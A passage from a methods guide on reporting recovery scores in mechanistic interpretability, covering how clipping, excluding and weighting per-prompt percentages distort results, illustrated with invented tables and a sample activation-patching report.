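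Random circuits are an equally useful baseline. Mueller and colleagues found that these circuits had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, where lower is better. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, one published search method scored 0.83, worse than the 0.74 for random circuits.

Researchers should report steering results at several strengths, because a single percentage may mostly reflect the strength they chose. The vector that recovered 171% of the gain from reinforcement learning recovered only 41% at half strength. These results also show whether performance falls at higher strengths and whether side effects appear before the score passes 100%.

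### Clipping and excluding scores

Two 2026 papers that calculate a percentage for each prompt handle small denominators differently. Li and colleagues clip every score to between 0 and 1, while Datta and colleagues, studying letter counting, exclude pairs with small denominators.

An invented example with a floor of zero shows how much the rule matters:

| Prompt | Intact model | After the intervention | Recovery |
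|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 125% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 150% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 500% |

| How to combine the scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide the average outputs | 118% |
| Average the percentages | 213% |
| Clip each percentage to 0–100%, then average | 94% |
| Exclude denominators of 0.5 or less, then average | 117% |

Clipping keeps the fourth prompt from distorting the average, but it also makes an average above 100% impossible, so an overshoot on three of the four prompts looks like a shortfall. It also hides harm by raising negative scores to zero. If a patch scores 50% on half the prompts and −50% on the other half, its average is zero, but clipping raises that to 25%.

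Clipping can also distort comparisons between groups. Li and colleagues studied questions where the prompt includes a statement that a professor believes a wrong answer. They patched in states from a run without this hint and measured how far the margin for the right answer recovered. They compared questions where the hint had changed the model's answer with questions where it hadn't.

Suppose the hint lowers the margin by 8 on a question where it changes the answer, and patching raises the margin by 4, so recovery is 50%. On another question, where the answer doesn't change, the hint lowers the margin by 0.1 and patching raises it by 0.3. Recovery is 300%, which clipping reduces to 100%. The second question's clipped score is twice the first's, although patching moved its margin less than a tenth as far.

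Most of the study's tests found no greater recovery on the questions where the hint had worked. Li and colleagues acknowledge that clipping and unequal denominators limit what can be concluded from these results. They also set the score to zero if the denominator is smaller than 0.000001. This rule would rarely apply, but when it did, it would record an undefined result as no recovery.

Excluding prompt pairs keeps overshoots visible but changes which prompts the result describes. Datta and colleagues scored each prompt as the right answer's logit minus the average logit of two wrong answers. They kept a pair only if the clean score was above zero and more than 0.5 above the corrupted score. The first condition mostly selects prompts where the model already favours the right count.

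This restriction is serious in a study of why models fail to count. The patching results mainly describe prompts the models get right, but the study measured the suppression of right answers only on prompts they get wrong. Because the two kinds of evidence come from largely different prompts, neither fully confirms the other.

Datta and colleagues then average the remaining scores, weighting each by its absolute size so that many small effects don't hide a few large ones. Unlike clipping, this gives large scores more influence. Scores of 20%, 20% and 200% have an ordinary average of 80% but a weighted average of 170%. The weighted average can help researchers find prompts or positions with strong effects, but it isn't a fair estimate of how much behaviour a component restores.

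Researchers can avoid both clipping and exclusions by averaging the outputs before dividing. If they need a percentage for each prompt, they can report the median and the unclipped spread. If they exclude prompt pairs, they should report how many, describe how those prompts differ from the rest, and show the result with other cutoffs.

### A sample report

Suppose researchers train a direction on IOI sentences and patching it recovers 125%. With invented numbers throughout, they could report it like this:

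DAS trained one direction of the residual stream at the last token, in a layer near the end of the model, using cross-entropy on 500 pairs of sentences. The test used 1,000 new pairs with different names. In each pair, the corrupted sentence is the clean sentence with the two names swapped. Patching copies the clean run's value along the direction into the corrupted run. The recovery score is a ratio of average logit differences, with no clipping or exclusions.

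| Measurement | Result | What a different result could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, clean and patched logit differences | −2.0, 4.0 and 5.5 | Corrupted and clean scores close together: an unstable percentage |
| Recovery, with 95% interval | 125% (122% to 128%) | An interval that includes 100%: possibly no overshoot |
| Middle 90% of pairs | 98% to 155% | A few enormous scores: small denominators |
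| Right name is the top answer | 99% clean, 99% patched | More right answers than in the clean run: unused ability, or help from the patch |
| Recovery with three unrelated names as the corrupted sentence | 120% | About 100%: an excess that depends on the corrupted sentence |
| Whole state at the same site | 103% (101% to 105%), a ratio of 1.21 | About 125%: an opposing part elsewhere in the model |
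| Difference-of-means direction, without training | 101% | About 125%: an excess that doesn't depend on training |
| Performance destroyed by noising the trained direction | 123% | Far less: an interaction with the rest of the model |
| Recovery with later attention held fixed | 124% | A large drop: a route through attention that the model may not normally use |
| Twenty random directions | −1% to 2% | Similar scores: a site that responds to almost any change |
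| Recovery at 0.5, 0.8 and 1 times normal strength | 63%, 100% and 125% | A sudden jump: a later component switching on |

**Conclusion.** The state at this site carries nearly all the information needed to choose the right name. Patching the trained direction scores 22 points higher than patching the whole state, probably because of the training, since an untrained direction at the same site doesn't produce the extra points. The tests don't rule out a real feature in the same state that pushes towards the wrong name. The patch makes the model more confident in the right name but doesn't make it right more often.
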